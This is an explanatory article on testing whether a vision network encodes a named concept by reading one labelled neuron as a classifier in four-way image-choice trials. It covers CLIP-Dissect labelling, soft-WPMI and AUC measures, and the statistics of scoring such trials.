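# Testing whether a vision network encodes a named concept by using one of its neurons as a classifier

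## What it means for a network to encode a named concept

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and computes a large set of numbers from it, layer by layer. One way to test whether the network encodes a familiar concept, such as a rug or a calculator, is to give a single part of it a recognition task. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, illustrate the method with the word "rug". They first assign the word to one of the network's many internal units. They then run four photographs through the network, only one of which shows a rug, and count the photograph that produces the strongest response in that unit as the answer. Random guessing would be right one time in four.

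The unit tested is a neuron, which in the convolutional networks considered here means one channel of a layer. A channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so its response to a photograph is a grid of numbers, called the activation map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern and low values elsewhere. To rank photographs, the experimenter needs one number for each, and usually gets it by averaging the values in the map. That average is the neuron's activation for the photograph. Averaging can rank a faint response across the whole picture above a strong response to a small rug in one corner. For example, a map of four cells with a 4 and three zeros averages 1, while a map with 1.5 in every cell averages 1.5.

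The concept is the kind of thing that the word names, and the word attached to a neuron is the neuron's label. The concept neuron is the neuron that stands for the concept in the test. In each trial, the target is the photograph of the named thing, and the foils are the other photographs. A choice among n photographs is an n-way trial.

The experimenter uses the word only to choose which neuron to read and never feeds it to the network, so the method can test a network on words that were absent from its training. Ke and colleagues wanted to test such words on a model trained on one infant's head-camera video and the speech around the child. The word "rug", for example, does not occur in that speech.

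### Three claims in one word

Ke and colleagues write that the neurons labeled with a concept "are responsible for encoding the target concept." "Encoding" can mean at least three things here: one neuron may respond selectively to rugs, someone may be able to determine from the activations, by some method, whether the image contains a rug, or the network may use that information to produce its output. Evidence for one of these can be poor evidence for another.

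Selectivity combines several properties, which Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) distinguish using information theory in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. Let s be the feature of interest (rug or no rug) and r the neural response. They define sensitivity as I(s; r) / H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about s before observing the response and I(s; r) is the amount of that uncertainty the response removes. A value of 1 means that the response removes all uncertainty about s. Specificity measures how much of the variation in the response the feature accounts for. If a neuron's activation is always above some level for rugs and always below it for everything else, its sensitivity is 1. If its activation also varies within each group, with the colour of the rug or the lighting, this variation lowers its specificity, and Pohl and colleagues would also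 say that the neuron lacks invariance to colour and lighting.

All these measures depend on which other features the experimenter thought to vary. Pohl and colleagues imagine a test using a species of apple whose red fruit tends to be ripe and whose green fruit does not. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness, and the experimenter can detect the mistake only by testing apples that are both green and ripe.

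The claim that a concept can be read out of a network is nearly empty unless the readout method is limited. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that on the most permissive view any non-constant function of some data represents that data. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, and so do the raw pixels of a photograph. A sufficiently elaborate decoder could extract "rug" from either. Researchers usually ask whether the information is in a usable format, and the common standard is linear, meaning that a weighted sum of activations should separate rugs from the rest. This can work even if no single neuron is selective, because the information can lie in a pattern over many neurons (distributed coding).

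Whether a network uses an internal state is a causal question. Baker and colleagues allow that a state could hold relevant information in an easily decodable format without anything downstream ever using it. *Use and usability* leaves open whether such a state counts as a "representation", but some definitions exclude it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) sets two conditions: the part of the model must be active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating that part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. In its example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer do ordinary sums without it. Establishing the second condition requires an intervention, because observing activations is not enough. One such intervention is ablation, which means setting the neuron's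 activation to zero or another fixed value and seeing how the output changes.

The image-choice test measures selectivity directly, but in a rather weak, comparative form. A trial succeeds if the target produces a higher activation than every foil. Activations of 0.31 for the rug and 0.30, 0.29 and 0.12 for the foils count as a success, and so do activations of 9 for the rug and 0 for every foil. Consistent success also supports a readout claim, because reading one neuron is about the simplest readout there is. Failure doesn't rule out a readout claim, since the information may be spread over other neurons. Neither result shows whether the network uses the information.

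A selective neuron can still be said to encode a concept. Baker and colleagues decline to rank their levels of representation and hold that different levels suit different research projects. But measuring selectivity alone doesn't justify reporting that the network "uses" or "understands" the concept.

### What "training-free" means

Ke and colleagues call their procedure, NeuronClassifier, training-free, which is accurate for the test itself. The test doesn't involve adjusting the network's weights or fitting a classifier on top of the network. It also needs no threshold, because the rule just picks the largest of n numbers.

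Using a single neuron as a classifier differs from training a linear probe, the standard tool for readout claims. To build a probe, a researcher collects photographs labelled "rug" and "not rug", and an optimiser weights every neuron so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Because it has thousands of weights, the probe may learn the distinction from the labelled photographs by combining features that the network never combined itself. A sceptic can then attribute the distinction to the probe rather than the network. This objection is much weaker against a single neuron used without further training, which is the main attraction of the method.

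The test still depends on earlier training. The network under test was trained, and that training is supposed to be the reason for any rug neuron it has. The labels usually depend on training too. Ke and colleagues take theirs from CLIP-Dissect, which matches each neuron's responses to words using CLIP, a separate network trained on a very large collection of images and text from the internet. They describe CLIP as a "well-pretrained miner". So the connection between the word "rug" and the look of rugs comes from CLIP, and the infant-video model supplies a neuron whose responses happen to line up with that connection. This is compatible with their hypothesis, which is about visual concepts and not words, but it means that the "training-free" method still relies on outside knowledge of rugs.

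Reading one neuron is mathematically the same as using a linear probe in which every weight but one is zero. Someone still has to look at data to choose which weight that is. This choice leaves some room for the test to succeed because of the selection rather than because of what the network encodes, but far less than fitting thousands of weights does.

### Earlier classifiers made of one neuron

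The practice is older than NeuronClassifier. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could develop a face detector without being told which images contained faces. The idea came from neuroscience, where a brain cell that responds to one very specific class of thing is informally called a "grandmother neuron". They trained a nine-layer autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, one frame per video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

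They then tested each neuron on 37,000 images, 13,026 of which were faces. For each neuron they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, called everything above the threshold a face, and kept the best accuracy. The best neuron reached 81.7%, which is less impressive than it sounds because calling every image "no face" already scores 64.8%. Better comparisons are the best of 100,000 simple linear filters, at 74.0%, and the best neuron in the same architecture with random weights, at 67.0%. The neuron and its threshold were chosen using the same images that they were scored on, which inflates the result. But the best random-weight neuron was also chosen by a search, and it scored only 2.2 points above the "no face" baseline, so most of the gap between 67.0% and 81.7% must come from training.

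To test whether faces in the training data mattered, Le and colleagues retrained the network without the frames in which a face-detection program found a face. The best neuron's accuracy at detecting faces fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best linear filter. Other neurons detected human bodies with about 77% accuracy and cat faces with about 75%, compared with 67 to 68% for the best linear filters.

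The other well-known case involves text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They found a sentiment neuron by accident. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they were fitting a linear classifier for positive and negative reviews, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and noticed how few units it kept. One of those units tracked sentiment almost by itself. With a fitted threshold, it classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

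Using the full set of units adds only 0.58 percentage points over using the single unit, so on this dataset one unit holds nearly all the information about sentiment that a linear readout can find. Information about a concept need not be concentrated this way. The face experiment doesn't show that it was, because Le and colleagues gave no score for a face classifier fitted to all their neurons together.

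Radford and colleagues also tested the use claim. They fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, and the reviews were mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1. The control was imperfect, since some of the "negative" reviews contained friendly sentences, but the experiment provides a kind of evidence that an accuracy score cannot.

Neither classifier was strictly training-free, since each needed a threshold chosen using labelled examples of the concept. Both also classified one item at a time as yes or no, which requires a single cut-off that works across the whole test set. An n-way trial only requires the right order among a handful of images, so the 81.7% for faces is not directly comparable with a percentage from four-way trials, where chance is 25%.

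### The looking test for infants

The image-choice format comes from a different source, research on children too young to talk. An infant may understand "shoe" long before saying it, and won't reliably point at a shoe on request. Golinkoff, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (1987), in *The eyes have it*, got around this by showing two videos side by side while a voice said something that matched only one of them. In three experiments, on nouns, verbs and word order, children looked more at the matching screen. The test is called the intermodal preferential looking paradigm, and in its first use 17-month-olds showed they understood nouns such as "boat" and verbs such as "wave".

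In a simple trial, an infant sees a shoe next to a hand and hears "Where is the shoe?" *The Eyes are a Window on Language Acquisition* (Golinkoff, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2015) describes the set-up. The infant sits on a parent's lap, with the parent's eyes closed or covered so that the parent cannot give the answer away. A hidden camera films the infant's gaze, and a coder who does not know which side held the target measures the looking time. Two thirds of the looking time on the shoe would be a good result, and according to *Novel methodology to examine cognitive and experiential factors in language development*, many researchers take anything above 50% as a sign that the child identified the named picture.

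A closely related test, looking-while-listening, uses two or more pictures of familiar objects and has worked with children as young as six months. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, say they based their own tests of networks on it, using one word, one video frame from the target category and three from other categories. Ke and colleagues trace the same four-image format to the intermodal preferential looking paradigm. They examined the infant-video model introduced in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. The original test of that model was fairly close to the infant test, since the model received the word along with the pictures and the picture that best matched the word was the answer. NeuronClassifier keeps the pictures but uses a neuron in place of the word.

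The four-image format leaves out some of the infant test's safeguards, including the salience trial. Some pictures attract a child's eye more than others regardless of what is said, so an infant study usually starts by showing the child the same two pictures with a neutral question such as "What do you see?" Golinkoff, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Twenty-Five Years Using the Intermodal Preferential Looking Paradigm to Study Language Acquisition*, call equal attractiveness a premise of the method. They also report that researchers have checked its results against what parents say their children understand. With a network, a photograph of a large, heavily patterned rug may produce high activations in a great many neurons, including the one labelled "hammer", and it would then win its own trial for reasons that have little to do with rugs. The counterpart of a salience trial would be to test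 neurons with other labels on the same four photographs and count how often the rug still wins.

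## Labelling the neurons and choosing one for the concept

Before running any trials, NeuronClassifier chooses a neuron to stand for "rug" by labelling every neuron in the network with a word, using CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022). CLIP-Dissect takes three inputs: the network under test, a collection of labelling images, and a concept set, which is a fixed list of words that can serve as labels. The images need no captions, and the experimenter can choose the images and the words independently of each other.

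### How CLIP-Dissect arrives at a word

CLIP consists of two networks trained together. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, so the inner product of two embeddings indicates how well the text fits the image.

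The experimenter first fills in a table, P, with a row for each labelling image and a column for each word. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the embeddings of image i and word j. This step doesn't use the network under test. The experimenter then runs the same images through that network and records each neuron's activation for each image, which gives every neuron a column of numbers as long as the columns of P. Finally, the experimenter compares each neuron's column with every word's column and labels the neuron with the word whose column is most similar.

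The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Oikarinen and Weng compared four measures on the final layer of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each neuron in that layer stands for one class, so they knew the correct labels. Averaged over four sets of labelling images, cosine similarity between the two columns gave the right class name for only 10% of the neurons, compared with 77% for their preferred measure, soft-WPMI (a soft version of weighted pointwise mutual information). They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

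Soft-WPMI scores a word t for a neuron k as follows:

score(t, k) = Σ log[1 + w(x) · (p(t|x) − 1)] − λ · log p(t)

The sum is over the labelling images x, and p(t|x) is the probability CLIP gives to the word t for image x. To compute it, the experimenter multiplies the image's row of P by a constant (10 in the paper) and applies a softmax, which turns the row into positive numbers that add up to 1.

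The weight w(x) is the assumed probability that the image shows whatever the neuron responds to. Oikarinen and Weng rank the images by how strongly they activate the neuron. The weight falls linearly from 0.998 for the first image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. An image with weight 0 adds log 1, which is 0, so only the top hundred images affect the sum. For those images, the bracketed term is close to p(t|x), so the sum is high when CLIP assigns the word a high probability for all of them.

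"Soft" means that the bracket can't fall below 1 − w(x). The top image can therefore lower a word's score by at most about 6.2 (log 0.002 ≈ −6.2), and the hundredth by at most about 3.5 (log 0.03 ≈ −3.5). In the older version, WPMI, each weight is either 0 or 1, so a near-zero probability on one image can give a very low score to a word that fits all the others.

The second term corrects for words that fit almost any photograph. To calculate p(t), the experimenter multiplies the brackets together for each neuron in the layer, then averages the products. This average measures how well the word fits a typical neuron's top images. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 1, the paper's setting, a score of 0 means that the word fits this neuron's images as well as it fits those of the layer's neurons on average.

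### Five images, three words, two neurons

Suppose the concept set contains only "rug", "hammer" and "zebra", and the layer has two neurons. The numbers here are invented, except for the probabilities, which are computed from the similarities using the softmax just described.

| Labelling image | Similarity in P (rug / hammer / zebra) | Probability (rug / hammer / zebra) | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
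| Plain rug | 0.30 / 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.78 / 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Patterned rug | 0.28 / 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Hammer | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Zebra | 0.12 / 0.06 / 0.32 | 0.11 / 0.06 / 0.83 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Striped shirt | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example counts only the top two images, with weights 0.998 and 0.97. For neuron A, these are the two rugs. Its product for "rug" is (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.78) × (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.72), or 0.5685. The other products are calculated the same way, and each score is the logarithm of the ratio of a neuron's product to the average product for that word.

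| | rug | hammer | zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product for neuron A | 0.5685 | 0.0167 | 0.0188 |
| Product for neuron B | 0.0412 | 0.0143 | 0.4517 |
| Average | 0.3048 | 0.0155 | 0.2353 |
| Score for neuron A | **0.62** | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| Score for neuron B | −2.00 | −0.08 | **0.65** |

Neuron A gets the label "rug", which is sensible. Neuron B gets "zebra", although it responds more strongly to a striped shirt than to a zebra and is presumably a stripe detector. The concept set has no word for stripes, and "zebra" is the closest available. This spurious label scores slightly higher than "rug" does for neuron A. Neither neuron is labelled "hammer", because it is not the best-scoring word for either.

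Labels for neurons in the middle of a network are much harder to check, because nobody knows the right answer. Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators judge whether the label matched the ten top images for each of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The labels matched about 65.5% of the time, with a "maybe" counted as half. In a larger crowdsourced study, the labels averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale and words picked at random averaged 2.61, so the raters were fairly lenient. Both studies also used only the images that activated each neuron most. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled from the top 1% and top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, many of the images had little to do with the label. This matters for the image-choice test, because the photographs in a trial need not be among a neuron's most activating ones.

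### Matching by overlap and by ranking

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), summarising *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describes most labelling methods as having the same three components: a way to represent the neuron, a source of information about which images contain the concept, and a similarity measure. CLIP-Dissect gets the concept information from CLIP, while two other well-known methods get it from labelled datasets and measure similarity differently.

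In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) test whether a neuron is active where a concept appears in the image. Their dataset, Broden, marks which pixels belong to each of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects. For each neuron, they find the threshold that only 0.5% of the positions in its activation maps exceed. They enlarge each map to the size of the photograph, mark the region above the threshold, and compare that region with the concept's pixels. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one, with both areas summed over the dataset. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the neuron is labelled with the one that has the highest IoU, and if none does, it gets no label.

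The cut-off of 0.04 is very low partly because of the 0.5% threshold. If rugs covered 5% of all pixels, a neuron whose marked region lay entirely on rugs would still reach an IoU of only about 0.1, because its region is a tenth the size of theirs. The rule favours neurons that respond in the right place, which CLIP-Dissect can't do because averaging a map discards the positions. But the rule requires someone to outline every concept in thousands of photographs.

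*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a method that needs only a yes or no for each image and concept. It scores a concept by its AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. In the toy case, neuron B's activation for the zebra (0.7) is higher than for three of the other four images, so the AUC for "zebra" is 0.75. "Hammer" scores 0.25 and "rug" 0.17, so INVERT would choose "zebra", the same mistake CLIP-Dissect makes. If someone added "striped" to the concept set and tagged the zebra and the shirt with it, "striped" would score 1 and replace "zebra". INVERT also includes a significance test (the Mann–Whitney test), which can reveal a label that fits no better than chance.

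Of these measures, AUC is closest to what happens in a trial, because it compares whole images by their average activation. Labels chosen by overlap can have a much lower AUC than labels chosen by AUC itself. Bykov and colleagues used both measures to label the neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. In the network's third block of layers, the labels chosen by overlap had a mean AUC of 0.55, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance, while those chosen by AUC averaged 0.88. So a neuron labelled by overlap could mark the right patch of a photograph and still rank whole photographs almost at random.

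AUC barely drops when a label is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to rocking chairs and folding chairs and to nothing else, in a set of 50,000 photographs with 50 of each kind. The label "rocking chair" misses half of what the neuron responds to, but its AUC is about 0.9995, because the 50 folding chairs are a tiny share of the 49,950 photographs without rocking chairs. Bykov and colleagues found that unrestricted searches tend to settle on a single narrow class, and suggested setting a minimum size for the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested 18 measures with missing and superfluous concept labels. AUC failed these tests, while IoU and plain correlation passed, and the paper advises against relying on AUC alone.

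### Choosing the neuron

Several neurons can end up with the label "rug". Ke and colleagues keep only the one with the highest similarity score for "rug", which they say minimises the risk of a spurious label. This helps when one of the neurons is a real rug detector, but not when only one neuron has the label or when all of them are wrong. Oikarinen and Weng also suggest treating a neuron as uninterpretable if its soft-WPMI score is 0.16 or less. Evaluators gave labels above that cut-off an average of 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for the rest. About 30% of the neurons in one network and 22% in another fell below the cut-off. The three steps of NeuronClassifier include no such cut-off, so every neuron gets a label, even if it fits poorly.

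The order of the steps matters more, because when labelling comes first, a concept is tested only if it is some neuron's best word. In the toy case, "hammer" is not the best word for any neuron, so it would drop out without counting as a failure. In the infant-video model, slightly more than half of the object classes dropped out this way. NeuronClassifier's reported accuracy is an average over the remaining concepts, which are probably the ones that single neurons match best.

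A concept can also go untested, or be tested with a worse neuron than it could have had, because a neuron that detects it scores higher for another word. For example, one neuron might score 0.9 for "rug" and 1.0 for "carpet", while another neuron's best word is "rug", with a score of only 0.4. Labelling the neurons first assigns the first neuron to "carpet" and leaves the second to be tested on rugs. Without the second neuron, rugs wouldn't be tested at all, even though the first may be excellent at finding them.

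The alternative is to start from the concept and search all the neurons for the one that matches it best, as Le and colleagues did to find the best face neuron. In the carpet example, this search would pick the neuron with 0.9. For "hammer" in the toy case, using AUC, it would pick neuron A, whose activation is higher for the hammer than for two of the other four images. This gives an AUC of 0.5, which is chance level, so the trials would probably show that neither neuron is useful for detecting hammers. It seems better to find this out than to leave hammers out of the results.

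Bykov and colleagues ran a larger concept-first search to reuse networks without further training. They took 46 object classes from Caltech101, found the closest ImageNet concept for each, and chose the neuron with the highest AUC for that concept, using only ImageNet images. They then classified the Caltech photographs with those 46 neurons. Unlike an image-choice trial, this meant comparing different neurons on the same photograph, so they first had to put the activations on a common scale. Chance accuracy was about 2%. The best of the four networks, a DenseNet-161, reached 62.5% in the results table (the text gives 69.5%), and the other three reached between 40% and 47%.

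Concept-first selection has drawbacks too. It always returns a neuron, and the best of thousands can score well on the labelling images by luck. It also lets one neuron stand for several concepts. In another experiment, Bykov and colleagues matched 1,473 concepts to a layer with 1,024 neurons, so some neurons had to serve more than one. A neuron that serves both "boat" and "ship" might pass both tests without telling boats from ships. Labelling first prevents this because each neuron gets only one word, and it requires the neuron to match "rug" better than every rival word. Concept-first selection still seems the better default for testing whether a network encodes a given list of concepts, provided that the experimenter reports the result for every concept.

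### Layers, averages, words and images

The user of either approach has four more decisions to make.

Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in the early layers of their networks and more objects and parts in the last convolutional layer, so a search for rugs should include the late layers. NeuronClassifier labels the whole network, which avoids missing a rug neuron in an unexpected layer. But soft-WPMI's correction term is an average over one layer, so scores from different layers may not be comparable. Choosing the highest score across layers could favour a neuron because few other neurons in its layer fit the word.

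**Average or maximum.** Taking the maximum of a map keeps the response to a small rug from being diluted by the rest of the image, but a single stray high value can determine the result. Most of the methods here average by default. Bykov and colleagues switched to the maximum for networks that label individual pixels, where a small object may occupy only a few positions. Labelling and trials should use the same summary, or the label will describe a different number from the one being tested. Some other architectures don't need this step. For example, each neuron in the vision transformer layers that *LINE* (2026) labels already gives one number per image.

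**Concept set.** The set has to contain the words to be tested, and a longer list gives each neuron a better chance of an accurate label. On the final layer of the ResNet-50, going from 3,000 to 20,000 common English words raised the similarity in meaning between the labels and the true class names from 0.42 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is identical. Restricting the list to the 1,000 class names raised it to 0.97, but the task is much easier when the right answers are on a short list. Ke and colleagues used 30,427 words: the 30,000 most common in English, the cleaned vocabulary of the speech around the child, and the names of the test classes. With a list this long, a neuron is less likely to be labelled "rug" just because no better word is available, but there are also more near-synonyms that can become the neuron's label instead of "rug".

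**Labelling images.** The images should generally resemble what the neuron responds to. Choosing among the 1,000 class names, soft-WPMI correctly labelled 95% of the ResNet-50's final-layer neurons with ImageNet photographs, but 46% with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Leaving out one kind of image can change a label. INVERT had labelled one neuron of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 "African chameleon". When Bykov and colleagues added photographs with Chinese and Latin watermarks to the labelling images, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. CLIP-Dissect can still sometimes name a concept that its images don't contain. Using CIFAR-100, which has no dogs, it gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons in the ResNet-50's final layer.

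Ke and colleagues included the test collection, photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, in their labelling images. They argue that such pictures suit an infant model better than ImageNet's do. However, labelling neurons with the same kind of picture used in the trials, and partly with the same pictures, can inflate the scores.

### CLIP's mistakes and contrastive labels

*CoSy* (2024) notes a drawback of CLIP-Dissect, which is that its labels come from CLIP, a model that is itself hard to interpret. CLIP's confusions end up in the labels. Oikarinen and Weng report a real case of the zebra mistake, in which CLIP-Dissect labelled a neuron in the first layer of a ResNet-152 "zebra", although it probably just detects stripes. This happened even though "stripes" was apparently in the concept set, since the method gave that label to a neuron in another network. They also report that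 the method labelled a neuron for blue "underwater" and missed one for white backgrounds entirely. They warn that it may not work on subjects CLIP knows little about, such as astronomical images. The missed white-background neuron is a particular worry for Ke and colleagues' test, because every photograph in their test collection has a white background.

Much of the trouble with labels comes from looking only at the images that activate a neuron most. If most photographs of cobwebs also contain a spider, the top images for a cobweb neuron will look like a collection of spiders. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that describing the top images is not enough to understand a neuron, and replaces the single-word label with a weighted sum of concepts fitted to predict the neuron's activation. Such a label could record that a neuron responds mostly to rugs and somewhat to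 tiled floors, which would help predict which foils are likely to activate it.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, keep the single label but add images that should activate the neuron and don't. For each of the neuron's top 30 images, they find the most similar image, according to CLIP, among those that activate the neuron less than average. For a cobweb neuron, this might be a spider without a web. They then remove from the embedding of the top image what it shares with its counterpart:

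adjusted embedding = u − γ · (u · v) · v

Here u is the embedding of the top image, v is that of its counterpart, both have length 1, and γ sets how much of u's component along v to remove. Setting γ = 1 removes all of it. Bouanani and colleagues add up the adjusted embeddings, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and choose the word whose embedding has the largest inner product with the sum.

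In one example, methods that used only the most activating images labelled a neuron "spider" or "garden spider". The contrastive method labelled it "spider web", and one of the neuron's five most activating images shows a web without a spider. The average gain over CLIP-Dissect was small, though. On images generated from the labels, the neurons of a ResNet-50 reached on average 34% of their maximum activation with the contrastive labels and 31% with CLIP-Dissect's. For a ResNet-101, the figures were 37% and 36%.

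The subtraction can also remove too much. The counterparts for an elephant neuron were other animals from the same habitat, and with γ = 1 the label changed from "elephant" to "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 restored the label "elephant". For photographs of skin lesions, the top images and their counterparts had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector 0.28 times as long as the original. With only the standard diagnostic labels, the contrastive method did worse than CLIP-Dissect on these photographs.

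Bouanani and colleagues also used contrastive images to generate new candidate labels, by showing them alongside the top images to a model that can describe pictures. The model proposed 529 different labels for 200 neurons when it saw both sets and 390 when it saw only the top images. More specific labels are useful for finding out what a neuron does but awkward for NeuronClassifier, which needs the exact class name. A neuron labelled "fringed wool rug" would no longer count as a rug neuron, and coverage would fall. The contrastive score is better suited to a search that starts from a concept, because the experimenter can score every neuron for the word "rug" and use the subtraction to lower the scores of neurons that respond to the floorboards around the rug.

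## Running and scoring the image-choice trials

Once the experimenter has chosen a neuron for "rug", running the trials takes only a few lines of code. In each n-way trial, the experimenter reads the neuron's activation for each of the n images, picks the image with the highest activation, and counts the trial as correct if that image is the target.

Suppose the neuron's activations for the four images are 0.82, 0.31, 0.44 and 0.79. The rule picks the first image because its activation is highest. The trial is correct if that image shows the rug, even though the fourth image scored only 0.03 lower. If the fourth image shows the rug, the trial is wrong, although the neuron responded to it almost as strongly. Only the order of the activations matters, so doubling all of them would not change any result.

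The scoring needs a rule for ties, because many networks replace negative values with zero, so a neuron may return exactly 0 for all four images. Most software then picks the first image in the list. If the program always lists the target first, a neuron that never responds will score 100%. Breaking ties at random fixes this, as does giving 1/k of a point when the target is one of k images tied for the top score.

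The full test repeats the trial for every concept that has a neuron. Ke and colleagues use four images per trial and five trials per concept, and draw the three foils at random from other classes. Random foils can make a trial easy for the wrong reasons. A concept's score is its share of correct trials, and the overall score is the average over concepts. An image's activation doesn't depend on the other images in the trial, so the experimenter needs to run each image through the network only once and can build any number of trials from the stored activations.

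### What the score measures

Take one photograph of a rug, and let F be the share of non-rug photographs that activate the neuron less than it does. A randomly drawn foil scores below this rug with probability F, and n − 1 independently drawn foils all score below it with probability F^(n−1). Averaging over the rug photographs gives the score to expect:

expected n-way accuracy = average over targets of F^(n−1)

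*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) proves the equivalent result for a classifier that scores one image against many labels. The same argument applies here, where one label is scored against many images.

Suppose three rug photographs outscore 100%, 90% and 50% of the non-rugs. In four-way trials they win with probability 1, 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.5³ = 0.125, so the expected accuracy is 62%. It is 80% in two-way trials and 50% in eight-way trials. The power has to be taken for each target before averaging. Cubing the two-way average instead would give a four-way accuracy of only 51%.

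If the neuron's activation is unrelated to rugs, each of the n images is equally likely to produce the highest activation, so chance accuracy is 1/n.

With two images, the formula reduces to the average of F. This is the chance that a random target outscores a random non-target, which is the AUC. The result comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well people distinguish a faint signal from noise. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) credit it to Green and Swets's 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* and stress that the proof assumes nothing about how the two sets of scores are distributed. In *A general area theorem for the same–different paradigm*, Micheyl and Dai (2008) state the theorem for an "unbiased observer", because a person may favour the picture on the left whatever it shows. A neuron's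 score doesn't depend on which side the picture is on, so the test avoids this bias if the software treats ties fairly.

The formula also makes it unnecessary to sample trials. Five random trials per concept give a noisy estimate of a score that the experimenter could calculate exactly from the stored activations. If a target outscores b of the m available non-targets, its exact score in n-way trials is the number of ways to choose n − 1 images from those b, divided by the number of ways to choose n − 1 images from all m. For example, a rug photograph that outscores 370 of 404 non-targets wins (370 × 369 × 368) / (404 × 403 × 402) of all possible four-way trials, or 76.8%. Zheng and colleagues use the same counting argument to average over every subset of classes.

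### Converting a four-way score

Percentages from trials of different sizes aren't directly comparable, and converting them requires an assumption about the activations. The usual one is that targets and non-targets both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and that the two means are d standard deviations apart. The expected accuracy is then

∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. The integral runs over every activation x that the target could have, and Φ(x) plays the part of F.

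Solving this for an accuracy of 77% in four-way trials, close to the published figure for the infant-video model, gives d = 1.76. Hacker and Ratcliff's (1979) *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, computed for experiments on perception and memory, lists the same value. For two images the integral simplifies to Φ(d/√2), so the AUC is about 0.89. For other values, psyphy's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* describes a function in R.

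Real activations are often far from a bell curve, and a neuron may give zero for most images and large values for a few. Some limits hold for any distribution because the average of F³ is known to be 0.77. The two extremes are that every target outscores about 92% of the non-targets (0.92³ ≈ 0.77), or that 77% of the targets outscore every non-target and the remaining 23% outscore none. The last column of this table shows the range between those extremes.

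| Images per trial | Chance | Expected accuracy, bell curves | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 89% | 77–92% |
| 4 | 25% | 77% | 77% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 64% | 54–77% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 40% | 7–77% |

Each row describes a neuron with the same four-way score. That score narrows the AUC to a fairly small range, but it is a very poor predictor of the neuron's score in 32-way trials.

Accuracy falls as n grows for any neuron on which some non-targets can outscore the target. Ke and colleagues report such a decline and suggest that reducing each activation map to one number may be partly responsible. That reduction may well lower F, but it would do so at every n, and the extra foils are enough to explain the decline.

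Trials with few images can also rank two neurons in the wrong order. Suppose every target outscores 90% of the non-targets on neuron A, while on neuron B 70% of the targets outscore every non-target and the rest outscore none. With four images per trial, neuron A scores 73% and neuron B scores 70%. With 32 images, neuron A scores 4% and neuron B still scores 70%. Rendle (2019) found the same problem in recommender systems, which researchers often evaluate by ranking one relevant item against a small random sample of others. The sampled scores don't reliably show which system is better on the full catalogue, even on average, and with very small samples all the usual ranking measures reduce to the AUC.

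Four images per trial may be preferable to two because, according to *d' and variance of d' for four-alternative forced choice (4-AFC)*, a four-way test is slightly more powerful than a two-way or three-way test for the same separation. This advantage applies to a fixed number of trials, but an experimenter with the stored activations can compute the expected accuracy for several values of n, the number of images per trial, without rerunning the network. How accuracy falls as n increases shows whether a few targets fail badly or all of them fail a little.

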